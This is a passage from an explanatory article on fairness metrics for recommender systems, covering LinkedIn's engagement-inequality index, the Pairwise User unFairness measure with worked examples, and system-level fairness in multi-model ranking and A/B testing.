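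LinkedIn applied the index to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Each month, a team reviewed those with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who had run them. Many changes that had no effect on average engagement still helped some members and hurt others. LinkedIn cancelled one promotion of a feature after finding that it made engagement more unequal. Alerts about new jobs reduced inequality, as did improvements to a version of the app for slow connections. The alerts helped poorly connected members most, probably because these members were less likely to hear about the jobs from contacts.

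Lower inequality in engagement does not always benefit users. Bundling notifications reduced inequality because it mainly affected the most active members. They may have been better off if they visited less because the site interrupted them less, but if they missed things they wanted to see, this was levelling down. The inequality index is the same in both cases. It also treats a member who is happy to visit once a month as deprived compared with one who visits daily, whereas regret would compare each member with their own best outcome.

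The result can also depend on who takes part in the test. A feature offered only to active members might make them more equal to each other while widening the gap between them and everyone else, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues also estimate each feature's effect on inequality across the whole site.

Research on Twitter, now X, has mostly measured inequality in the attention that accounts receive. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), for example, uses the Gini coefficient. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) examined the posts that X recommended during the 2024 US presidential election from accounts that users did not follow. The average Gini coefficient of exposure was above 0.45, and right-leaning users had the most unequal feeds. These are measures of fairness to providers. They don't measure how well a feed suits its reader, who may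 or may not want one dominated by a few accounts.

### Comparing similar users

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), is the average over all pairs of users of

(how similar the two users are) × (the difference between their recommendation scores).

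Similarity and scores both run from 0 to 1. Suppose two jazz fans have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and an opera fan has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them.

| | Jazz fan 1 | Jazz fan 2 | Opera fan | Standard deviation | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| System 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The standard deviation is the same for both systems because it ignores which people are similar. PUF is five times as high for System 1, which serves one jazz fan much worse than the other. The Gini coefficient and measures of envy also ignore similarity. An earlier measure, UF, accounts for similarity but checks only whether similar people get similar items, not whether they like those items.

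To compare the measures, the researchers first gave every user a list of relevant items, then switched a further 10% of users to irrelevant items at each step. PUF and the standard deviation both peaked when about half the users had irrelevant items, which is when users differ most. The Gini coefficient kept rising as more users got irrelevant items, and UF hardly changed.

PUF is a poor substitute for maximum regret, though. It is zero if everybody gets equally useless recommendations. In tests of seven recommenders on data from a video app, PUF was lowest for the worst recommender, which found a relevant video for only about 4% of users. PUF also gives very little weight to users who are unlike everyone else. In the example, System 2 has the better score partly because no other user is similar to the neglected opera fan, and a user like that may well have the highest regret on the platform.

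Rampisela warns in an earlier thesis that researchers often adopt fairness measures without checking which recommendations would get the best and worst scores. For PUF, this check shows that a very low score can mean either that similar users all do well or that everyone does badly.

### Testing the whole system

Even a good measure can mislead if researchers apply it to only one part of a recommender. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design on large platforms. A fast program first picks hundreds or thousands of candidates from millions of items. Separate models then predict how likely the user is to view, click on or apply for each one. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds them up for each item and shows the items with the highest scores. Fairness audits mostly examine the separate prediction models.

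Those models can be perfectly accurate for everyone while the system serves one group badly. Suppose a job site can recommend one of two jobs. Most users mainly want interesting jobs to click on, so their true weights are 0.8 for clicks and 0.2 for applications. A minority want jobs worth applying for, and their weights are reversed.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Utility to majority | Utility to minority |
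|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous job | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Suitable job | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

If the site uses the majority's weights for everyone, it recommends the glamorous job to all users, and the minority get 37% less than they could have had. Improving the models would not help, because their predictions are already correct. Different weights might not help either if the program chooses candidates only for clicks and has already discarded the suitable job.

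Hsu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in utility between groups. One part of the bound comes from errors in the models, and the other parts come from errors in the weights. Making each model fair reduces only the first part. They propose testing different weights on live users to find those that maximise total welfare minus the gap between groups. As with other penalties for inequality, a platform would have to check that the gap did not shrink merely because the better-served group lost utility.

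Their analysis covers a single visit and leaves out the interests of providers, so it cannot detect the losses that Mladenov and colleagues describe. Ordinary A/B tests also have trouble detecting them. If a platform tries a subsidy on 1% of its users, the other 99% still largely determine which providers survive. Both groups choose from the same catalogue, so the test group gets worse matches with almost none of the later benefit. The myopic policy would win such a test even if it were worse for everyone in the long run. A fairer test would run each policy in a separate market with its own users and providers, such as a country or a language, for long enough that struggling providers had time to leave.
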